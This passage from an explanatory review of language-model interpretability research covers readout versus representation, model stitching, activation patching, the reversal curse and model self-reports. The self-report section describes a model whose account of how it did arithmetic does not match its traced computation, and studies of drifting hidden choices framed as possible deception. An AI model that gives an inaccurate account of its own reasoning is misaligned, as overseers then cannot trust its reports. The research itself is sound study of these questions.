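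Another result from Laubrock suggests that some base models lacked such a representation, at least in the form they use for simple statements. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with $d'$ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the same kind of probe tended to rank them correctly (0.69 and 3.05). The base models may therefore have represented the negated statements badly, in which case their wrong answers don't show a failure of the readout. A better test would be to train and test a probe on simple and negated statements together, because neither the match between city and country nor the word "not" would then predict the truth on its own.

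### Combining the layers of two models

A post-trained model starts from the weights of its base model, so the layers of the two still fit together. Laubrock used this for model stitching, a method that goes back to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi and that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed further:

1. Run the prompt through the lower layers of one model.
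2. Pass the hidden states at all positions to the upper layers of the other.
3. Measure $d'$ for the answers of this hybrid, and repeat with the switch at other layers.

Laubrock stitched base models to versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, since most of the change in OLMo 2 and Apertus occurs at that stage. Both models have 32 layers. On the textbook summaries, the results were:

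| | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above | 0.59 (8 base layers) | −0.01 (16 base layers) |
| Fine-tuned layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (8 fine-tuned layers) | −0.48 (6 fine-tuned layers) |

The hybrids largely follow their lower layers. If fine-tuning changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would determine the result. For the negated statements, the important layers were in the middle, from about layer 9 to 16.

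Stitching two models together can itself change the scores. One Apertus hybrid in the table is clearly worse than both of its parent models. Another, with a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom, reached 0.73 and was better than both. On simple factual statements the hybrids stayed close to their parent models, so stitching doesn't damage judgments in general. But the models judge those statements far better than chance, and a small disturbance affects those judgments less than it affects scores that barely separate the texts.

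### Copying states between models

Stitching exchanges the hidden states at every position. To find out which positions matter, Laubrock used activation patching between the two versions of a model, copying the states at only some positions. For Apertus on the textbook summaries, copying at layer 16 had these effects on $d'$:

| Positions copied | Base model with fine-tuned states | Fine-tuned model with base states |
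|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| The text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| The question after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

The results for OLMo 2 followed the same pattern. They do not show whether fine-tuning changed only the readout or also how the models read the text. By layer 16, the question's positions have already attended to the text, so they could reflect a change in how the model reads it.

The lower layers are therefore more informative. In OLMo 2, the text's own states accounted for none of the difference at any layer, which supports the conclusion about the readout. In Apertus, they accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of it in most of the lower layers tested. The instruction before the text already mentions humans and AI, so this may reflect a change in how Apertus reads a text after a cue that the task is to judge the author.

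For the negated statements, Laubrock copied the statement's states from the post-trained model into the base model and measured how much of the repair this reproduced. The largest share at any layer was 82% in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The 19% understates the statement's role in Gemma 3 4B. Copying the base model's statement states into the post-trained model lowered its $d'$ from 3.42 to 0.09, so the repaired answers depend on the new statement states, even though those states are not enough to repair the base model.

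In OLMo 2, the share was still 75% when the statement came before any mention of the task. The causal mask prevents the later question from influencing how the model encodes the statement, so fine-tuning must have changed how it encodes negated statements, and the repair comes largely from better reading. In all four models, the repair had reached the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network.

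### Training on 2,000 labeled judgments

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text. The labels were either correct or random. The $d'$ of the answers afterward, averaged over three training runs, was:

| Test texts | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
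|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers about news and textbooks but made those about chats worse than chance. A probe could still tell whether a person or an AI wrote a chat about as well as before ($d'$ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model), so the model had kept the information. It had learned to rely on the signs of AI in news, which are misleading in chats. To check this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers at 0.68, but at only 0.04 with the answers of the model trained on random labels. Most of the correlation remained after controlling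 for a classifier based on word frequencies. These results are the study's clearest evidence that training can change a readout while leaving the representation of the text nearly intact.

It doesn't explain why ordinary post-training makes authorship judgments worse. The 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline. The full training data for OLMo 2 contain 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true, but Laubrock found none in a search for requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text. This difference fits the idea that post-training improves the judgments it includes examples of, but it is only a correlation.

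A test with 1,600 hotel reviews fits the idea less well. Half of the reviews came from guests and half from people who had never stayed at the hotel. Probes separated the two groups with a $d'$ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers separated them with a $d'$ of only 0.00 to 0.86. Laubrock found no examples of this judgment in the training data either, yet post-training helped two models, hurt one and changed three very little. Its most consistent effect was to reduce the base models' bias toward judging positive reviews as genuine more often than negative ones.

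### Does post-training change only style?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, list three kinds of evidence for it. A base model can become a good assistant through training on a thousand examples, through a change to a small fraction of its weights, or sometimes through a well-written prompt. Critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

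Both sides rely on vague terms such as "knowledge", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best scores with a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training shortened the program needed by several orders of magnitude.

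Laubrock's training study supports the claim that adaptation needs little new information. About 2,000 labels were enough to make OLMo 2 use differences between texts that it already encoded. The claim that only style changes is harder to defend. The prompts fixed the answer format, and $d'$ measures how the model ranks the texts, so the rise from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus is a change in the judgment itself. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that fine-tuning mainly affects stylistic words, preserves the representation of meaning and acts on instructions mainly through the final layers. In OLMo 2, however, fine-tuning changed the states of the negated statement itself by layer 12 of 32, and the base model's upper layers could use those new states to give much better answers.

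## The reversal curse

The experiments so far put the text in the model's prompt. When a model answers from facts it met only in training, its success can depend on the order of the words in the training text. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can usually say what Daphne Barrington is known for. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it does no better than if it had never seen the sentence. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and defined it strictly. A model trained on "A is B" shows the curse if, when prompted with B, it gives A no higher probability than a random name. A bad decision threshold can't explain a failure that meets this definition, because the model doesn't rank the right name above the wrong ones.

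### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. The training data presented 30 of these facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, in separate documents. The last group was there to help the model learn that such facts can be turned around. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, this made 3,600 short documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on them and asked about the facts in new wordings. The largest model answered correctly this often:

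| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The models showed no sign of partial learning in the reverse direction. Across four model sizes with three training runs each, the probability of the right name never differed significantly from that of a random name, and in 11 of the 12 runs it was slightly lower. The result was the same with more data (40,000 documents), with other training settings and with a Llama model.

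The effect also appears with instructions. Llama-1 models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered more than 80% of the questions as instructed. The rate was less than 7% when the training instructions had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

Models easily make the same reversal when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed the original GPT-3 models three solved examples, then gave them a statement in one order and asked for it in the other. All four sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one.

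To test for the curse with real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

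This evidence is weaker. The researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training data contained each order. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without post-training had a similar gap. The pairs came from GPT-4's own correct answers about parents, so the comparison favors questions that ask for the parent.

### Newer models

For models from 2025, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports a much smaller gap. Its 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia articles. A direct question asks for what the article mentions second, and a reverse question asks for what it mentions first. Of the facts it encodes, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

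A fact counts as encoded here if the model can supply the second item when given either the article's text up to that point or a question in the same context. This selects facts that the model already knows in the article's order, so the gap may be even smaller for facts in general. But the web states many of these facts in both orders, so the results don't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

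When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The study concludes that models associate the two items in both directions and only have trouble recalling the association in one of them. But a one-way association is enough to explain this result. Suppose a model has learned only to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and Oasis is one of the options, the model can go from Oasis to the club and see that it matches. Thinking may help in the same way, if the model writes down candidates and checks each one.

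### Two objections

"A is B" does not always imply "B is A". Dogs are mammals, but a mammal need not be a dog, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would often be wrong. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description fits only one person, as Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. Berglund and colleagues also don't need the implication to hold every time. People often state the same fact in both orders, so training on "A is B" should lead a good predictor of text to assign at least a somewhat higher probability to "B is A", but the fine-tuned models showed no such increase.

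People also recall things more easily in one direction. Reciting the alphabet backward is slow, and memory experiments have repeatedly found backward recall harder than forward recall. GPT-5's gap of 9 points might be comparable, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as extreme as a drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. Much of the human evidence also comes from recalling memorized sequences, such as digits or poems, which is a different task from remembering who directed a film.

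### A model with one weight per direction

A toy model shows how the curse can arise. It has a separate weight $w_{x\to y}$ for every ordered pair of items and predicts what follows $x$ by

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{w_{x\to y}}}{\sum_z e^{w_{x\to z}}}$$

Training on "$x$, then $y$" reduces the loss $-\log P(y\mid x)$. The slope of this loss with respect to a weight $w_{x\to z}$ is $P(z\mid x)-1$ if $z=y$, and $P(z\mid x)$ otherwise. The slope is zero for every weight that starts from another item, including $w_{y\to x}$.

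Take four items, Daphne, Uriah, *Journey* and *Melodies*, with all weights at zero, and train on "Daphne, then *Journey*" with a step size of 1. In the first step, the weight from Daphne to *Journey* rises by 0.75 and the other three weights from Daphne fall by 0.25:

| | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of *Journey* after Daphne | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
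| Probability of Daphne after *Journey* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

More training brings the first probability as close to 1 as we like, but the second doesn't change. Daphne remains exactly as likely as Uriah, which is what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

A real language model shares its weights among all facts instead of having a separate weight for each pair, so training in one direction could in principle affect the other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Hanlin Zhu, Baihe Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the weights of a simplified one-layer transformer during training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A. If the weights start at zero, the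 probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B never rises above chance.

Berglund and colleagues suspect something similar happens in large models. An update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

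### Word order or the meaning of relations

Reversing a fact often changes the relation word as well as the order, from "father" to "son", for instance. A model might fail because it hasn't learned that these relations are inverses. Yihua Zhu, Qianying Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. If the training text says "A is the father of B", the questions differ as follows:

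| Question | Answer | Order | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | Same | Same |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Same | Inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | Same |

With a suitable amount of training, the models answered more than 95% of questions of the second kind correctly, so they had learned how "father" and "son" are related. Accuracy was far lower whenever the order was reversed. This was also true of symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no second relation word to learn. For people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

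This is good evidence that word order causes the failure, at least in small models with a few family relations. It also supports the toy model, in which only the order of the items matters. But the toy model implies that models can't learn reversal from other facts, which turns out to be too pessimistic.

### Names and the things they stand for

Boshi Wang and Huan Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each entity (a person or thing) was represented by a single learned vector instead of a name. The training data contained every fact in both directions for some entities but in only one direction for the others, and the test asked for the missing direction. Wang and Sun scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Models with 1 to 18 layers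 scored between 0.81 and 0.98. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, the models got 0.0% of the reversals right.

So a transformer trained to predict the next item can learn reversal as a general rule, as long as the task doesn't involve names. Wang and Sun propose two reasons names prevent this.

The first is inconsistency between two representations of the same person. When a name is in the input, the lower layers combine its tokens into one representation. When the model is about to write the name, another forms in the upper layers. Standard training does little to make the two match, so what the model learns about a person when the name is the answer may not be available when the name is in the question.

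The second is entanglement. The same weights produce the representations of different people, so an update for one person also changes the others. Suppose that activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in one layer produce the representations $a$ and $b$ of two people. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ then changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

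The second term is a correction for $b$. Suppose $\alpha=(1,1,0)$ and $\beta=(1,0,1)$, which might overlap because the two people share a first name. Then $\|\alpha\|^2=2$ and $\alpha\cdot\beta=1$, so the correction for $b$ affects $a$ with half the weight of $a$'s own correction.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. These models learned reversal to a considerable degree, but less well when they had more layers or when more entities shared each part of a name. With 20 entities per name part, some of the deeper models scored almost zero. Adding a memory layer, which gives each name practically its own storage, improved these models' results considerably, but the memory layer alone did not help a standard transformer.

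These experiments show that the two problems are enough to cause the curse, but not that they cause it in GPT-4. The repairs also depend on things the researchers knew about their artificial data, such as where each name ends and that no one has two names.

### Predicting the first item from the second

In the toy model, the obvious remedy is to train the weight from B to A. Some training methods do this without reversing any sentences. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. On a reversal task, GLM's accuracy was about 80% and Llama's was 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

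Masked diffusion models also learn by restoring hidden words, and they can use the text on both sides. When such a model restores "Daphne" in "[blank] is the director of *Journey*", it learns to predict the name from the title. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why the model can answer a reversed question, because in that question the missing name comes after *Journey* instead of before it.

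They analyzed a one-layer model in which the word B at position $j$ adds $\alpha_{ij}Y_{A,B}$ to the score of A at the blank position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on the positions, but $Y_{A,B}$, which is stored in the model's weights, does not, because the usual methods of encoding position affect queries and keys but not values. $Y_{A,B}$ corresponds to $w_{B\to A}$ in the toy model, the weight that next-word training never changes. Training on the blanked-out sentence increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the model can then use it whichever of A and B comes first, provided that the blank attends to B.

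Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average. For distances of up to 50 tokens, the correlation is at least 0.34. The proof assumes a relation between queries and keys that they have not established for real models. Experiments with two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, were consistent with the theory.

### One stored fact or two

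A model that answers in both directions may have stored a single fact that it can reach from either end, or two separate ones. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked into this with two kinds of training. One was masked-word training, as in BERT. The other was ordinary next-word training in which a copy of the sentence with some words masked comes before the complete sentence. They trained small models from scratch for the first dataset below and fine-tuned BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B for the other two. The test facts appeared in training in only one order, and accuracy on the reverse was:

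| Dataset | Masked words | Next word, with masked copy | Either method, first item never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-word training gave results near 0%. In the first dataset, it failed even though the training data contained all 40,000 possible statements except 200 reversals. The last column shows that success depends on masking the item that the reversed question asks for.

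The researchers then compared the models' internal activations at the answer's position and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also trained a linear probe to distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and some other fact. After next-word training with a masked copy, the probe couldn't tell reversals from unrelated facts. After masked-word training, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same item. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both training methods store the two directions as separate entries.

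This may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Where the answer goes, the model is preparing to write *Journey* for one question and Daphne for the other, so its activations would differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. A more direct test would be to take a model that answers in both directions and train it on a changed fact in only one direction, such as Daphne directing *Melodies*. If there is only one stored fact, the answer to "Who directed *Melodies*?" should change as well.

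### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-word training but added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A pretrained model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on forward facts and these sentences, got 50% of real-world reversals right. Without the added sentences, it got almost none right.

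This couldn't work if every pair had an independent weight, because training on "Alice is Alice" would change only the weight from Alice to Alice. But in the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyze, the weights are the product of two matrices, so gradient descent favors solutions with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). Such matrices tend to have simple, repetitive structure.

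A stripped-down case with two people and no relation words shows the effect. The columns stand for Alice and Bob in the question, and the rows for Alice and Bob as the answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left entry is the trained fact that Alice's husband is Bob. The diagonal entries come from the identity sentences. Nothing in the training data fixes $x$, the weight from Bob to Alice. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}$, which is 2.24 at $x=0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x=1$. The preference for a small norm therefore pushes $x$ to 1, which supplies the missing weight. Without the identity sentences, only the lower left entry is fixed, and the norm is smallest when all the others, including $x$, are zero.

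The proof also assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model must already represent the two relations as inverses. Ma and colleagues also mention an identity sentence that is more informative than the first example, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". If a model infers who Alice's husband is while reading this, it is effectively training on the reversed fact.

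Still, the result qualifies the finding of Coda-Forno and colleagues. With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model does have to predict the word "Alice", as their experiments require, but it never has to predict it from "Bob".

### Learning from training and from the prompt

When a model processes "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" during training, the hidden states at the film's title may well encode who the director is. But these states disappear after the training step, and only the change in the weights remains.

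The reversal curse differs from cases where the text is still in the prompt, because no reading-time representation is left to probe or patch, and repeating the question can't bring it back. Researchers could still probe the hidden states that the reversed question produces. If these encoded Daphne's name, the curse would be at least partly a readout problem, but Berglund and colleagues measured only the output.

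Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same data in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities in one order, the model almost never chose the right name for a description, although guessing among the four candidates would be right 25% of the time. Whatever the question, it always preferred names that had been the answer in training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, its accuracy was almost perfect.

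The advantage of the prompt was smaller for statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The unfamiliar words may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy with the dataset in the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for artificial languages defined by formal rules. Learning from the prompt depended more on which tokens the language used than fine-tuning did, and it was no better at generalizing to kinds of strings that were not in the examples.

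Models also have to learn to use facts in the prompt. When Yihua Zhu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 families, the models could infer "son" from "father" for people in the training data, but got almost nothing right for new families described in the prompt. With 10,000 families, accuracy on the new ones rose to 95%. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may be shallow matching, because a model can complete "A is the father of B. B is the son of" just by copying the other name.

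In one case, facts in the weights even worked better than facts in the prompt. Wang and Sun trained their modified model, which has entity prediction and a memory layer, on arithmetic puzzles made up of hundreds or thousands of statements like "X plus Y equals Z". It gave better answers than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the statements in their prompts. Solving such puzzles from the weights requires reversal, since the model has to get from the computed sum back to Z.

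### Augmentation and retrieval

If models can reverse facts in the prompt, they can also write the training data they lack. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the entire training set and asked what followed from each document in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on both the original and generated text made the model's accuracy on the celebrities close to its accuracy with the facts in the prompt. On a larger body of invented knowledge with 110 categories, this fine-tuning often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. The model still had difficulty with categories that had only one fact in the training data.

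*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more mechanical method, training on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names and other chosen phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne becomes "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversals than models trained normally. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare however large the training set is, and a rare fact may well appear in only one order.

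Both methods have to be applied before anyone asks a question. Retrieval searches a collection of documents after the question is asked and adds the relevant text to the prompt. A search for "A Journey Through Time" finds the sentence about Daphne Barrington whether her name or the title comes first. The model then only has to reverse a fact in its prompt, which even the smallest GPT-3 model could do. This should remove the curse for any fact the search can find, although the experiments described here did not test it.

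## Models' reports about their own judgments and thoughts

People also ask language models which of two sentences sounds better, how they worked out a sum, or what they are thinking about. The answer is a self-report, a statement by a model about its own judgments, internal states or way of working. Like an answer about a text, a self-report comes from a readout, so it may not match what happened inside the model. Researchers can often check whether it does, because they can measure many of these judgments and states while the model runs.

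### Judgments of grammar

A language model gives every sentence a probability, normally a higher one to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". One can also ask the model which sentence is better English. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. They also compared the probabilities of words after a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet" with those after a question about how the fragment continues. If a model reported its own predictions perfectly, "is" would have the same probability in both cases, and so would "are", but the models' probabilities differed. Probabilities measured directly, without a question, nearly always gave more accurate results, and the two methods agreed less as the task became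 less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model may know a rule of grammar even if it answers questions about the rule wrongly.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Below 70 billion parameters, the probabilities that models assigned to text were more accurate than their answers to questions, but in larger models the answers were more accurate. The main question was whether the models introspect, which the study defines as the degree to which a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than the answers of another model with nearly the same knowledge do. Agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities isn't enough, since two models that know English will agree about most sentences without any access to their own workings.

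For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, Song and colleagues computed

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{asked}}=\log P(\text{answer: }S_1)-\log P(\text{answer: }S_2)$$

The first experiment used eight wordings of the question and averaged over both orders of the sentences. The models included versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers at the start of training, which makes them about as similar as two models can be. On 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, the correlation between $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of its close relatives. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text,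 also found no sign of introspection.

The researchers also controlled for how closely two models' probabilities agree, and a model still had no advantage in predicting itself. This control has a blind spot. Suppose that the probabilities of two models correlate at 0.8, and that one of them produces its answers in one of three ways (the numbers are invented):

| Source of the answers | Correlation with its own probabilities | Correlation with the other model's |
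|---|---|---|
| Exact access to its own probabilities | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Noisy access to its own probabilities | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge of grammar that both models share | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A model with exact or noisy access does introspect, but its advantage in predicting itself is no larger than a similarity of 0.8 predicts, so the control would account for all of it. The low correlations rule out exact access. Shared knowledge fits the results best, because the answers matched the probabilities of dissimilar models better than the control predicted. But shared knowledge and noisy access produce similar results when correlations are this low, and the models may have a little access to their own probabilities. Large models' answers are good evidence about English grammar, the subject of the question, but poor evidence about the models' probabilities.

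### An explanation of mental arithmetic

A model can also say it used a method that researchers do not find when they trace its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel routes to add 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. One route estimates the sum, and another gets the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

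Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic without writing out the steps. The hidden states from the calculation are still available when the model is asked about its method, but its explanation apparently doesn't use what they contain about that method. Tracing captures only part of a model's computation, so it can't rule out that the model also does some carrying, but the model's explanation omits the routes the researchers found.

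### Reports that follow an internal state

Other self-reports do depend on the state they describe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. They applied the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, just before the answer. "Soccer" ranked high, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Swaps in 14 categories, such as animals and countries, had similar effects. As with the swap of "Spanish" for "French", this result partly follows from how the lens is defined.

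A harder test is whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its hidden states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) told models that "thoughts" might be injected into their activations and asked whether they detected any. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and named the concept, for example "all caps". It did so at the start of its reply, before the injection had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. The model may still have invented the rest of its description of the experience.

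Models don't detect injections consistently. *Latent Introspection* (2026) puts the detection rate of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20%. It also cites work in which models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the prompt, so they may only detect that something is unusual. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model detected many injections and gave no false alarms in 80 control trials. They often named the wrong concept, though, so detecting an injection and identifying it are apparently different abilities.

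Gurnee and colleagues tested only whether the model could identify an injected thought. They began its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, and let the model name it. Without any injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", a word that already ranked high in the lens at a comma in the user's message. The answer therefore seems to name something active in the hidden states, although the claim of an injection was false. Injecting "lightning" into the states of the user's message changed the answer to "lightning" but didn't make the model write the word earlier in its reply. This is better evidence of a report than the sport experiment provides, because a general push toward a word could have made it appear anywhere in the reply.

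They then asked which part of a concept's representation the report depends on. To get a vector for a concept, they saved the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into the closest combination of 16 lens directions, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. In the "think of a sport" experiment and its other categories, they swapped each part in turn, scaled to the same length:

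| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of the concept made up of lens directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The 5% disappeared when the researchers held the lens directions for the words at their normal values, so even this small effect passed through those directions. Comparing the two parts at equal length favors the smaller one, since the remainder is normally almost four times as long. But in the injection experiment, the remainder led to few correct reports even at several times the strength. Most of what the model encodes about a concept therefore does little to help the model name it.

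### Questions about an earlier choice

The sport experiment shows what determines the model's answer at the time it answers, but it doesn't show that the model picked soccer when told to think of a sport. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to follow such a choice over time in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. A model had to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten things, then answer yes-or-no questions from another model that tried to guess the choice. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, and continued the original without this question.

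GPT-4o changed its answer in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with things. Across all models, the answer changed at least once in nearly every game. Luo and colleagues treat the answers as the model's "belief state" and conclude that its hidden goal drifts, often while its replies in the game stay consistent.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there may have been no choice to drift from. The argument has three steps:

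1. A model reads "secretly choose a number between 1 and 10" and replies "DONE". In every run with these tokens, its hidden states are the same.
2. The question about its choice adds new tokens, and the model computes new hidden states before it answers.
3. If random sampling then produces "3" in one run and "7" in another, the difference arises at this last step. The earlier states can't have contained a 3 in one run and a 7 in the other.

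Researchers can mistake a model's later answer for evidence of an earlier choice, which Shkolnikov calls "deferred commitment". In one test, answers from Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B were spread over all ten options. When the prompt stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost vanished. They also kept to their own choice in about 99% of cases once it was in the text. The models can therefore keep a secret choice if one exists.

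Luo and colleagues turned off random sampling for most models, so chance can't explain why those models' answers changed. But each question came after a longer conversation than the last, so the model's internal state was different each time. If several options are almost equally likely, a small change in that state can put another one ahead.

The objection leaves open the possibility that a model sometimes makes a choice it hasn't written down. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, argue that such a decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware", because the stored keys and values depend only on the tokens and the weights. This claim is too strong, because the stored values can contain the result of a computation on the tokens, such as who has borrowed a drill, and a choice could be such a result. The choice would have to be the same in every run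 with the same tokens. To look for such a choice, researchers could train a probe on the states at "DONE", then change those states and see whether the later answer changes too.

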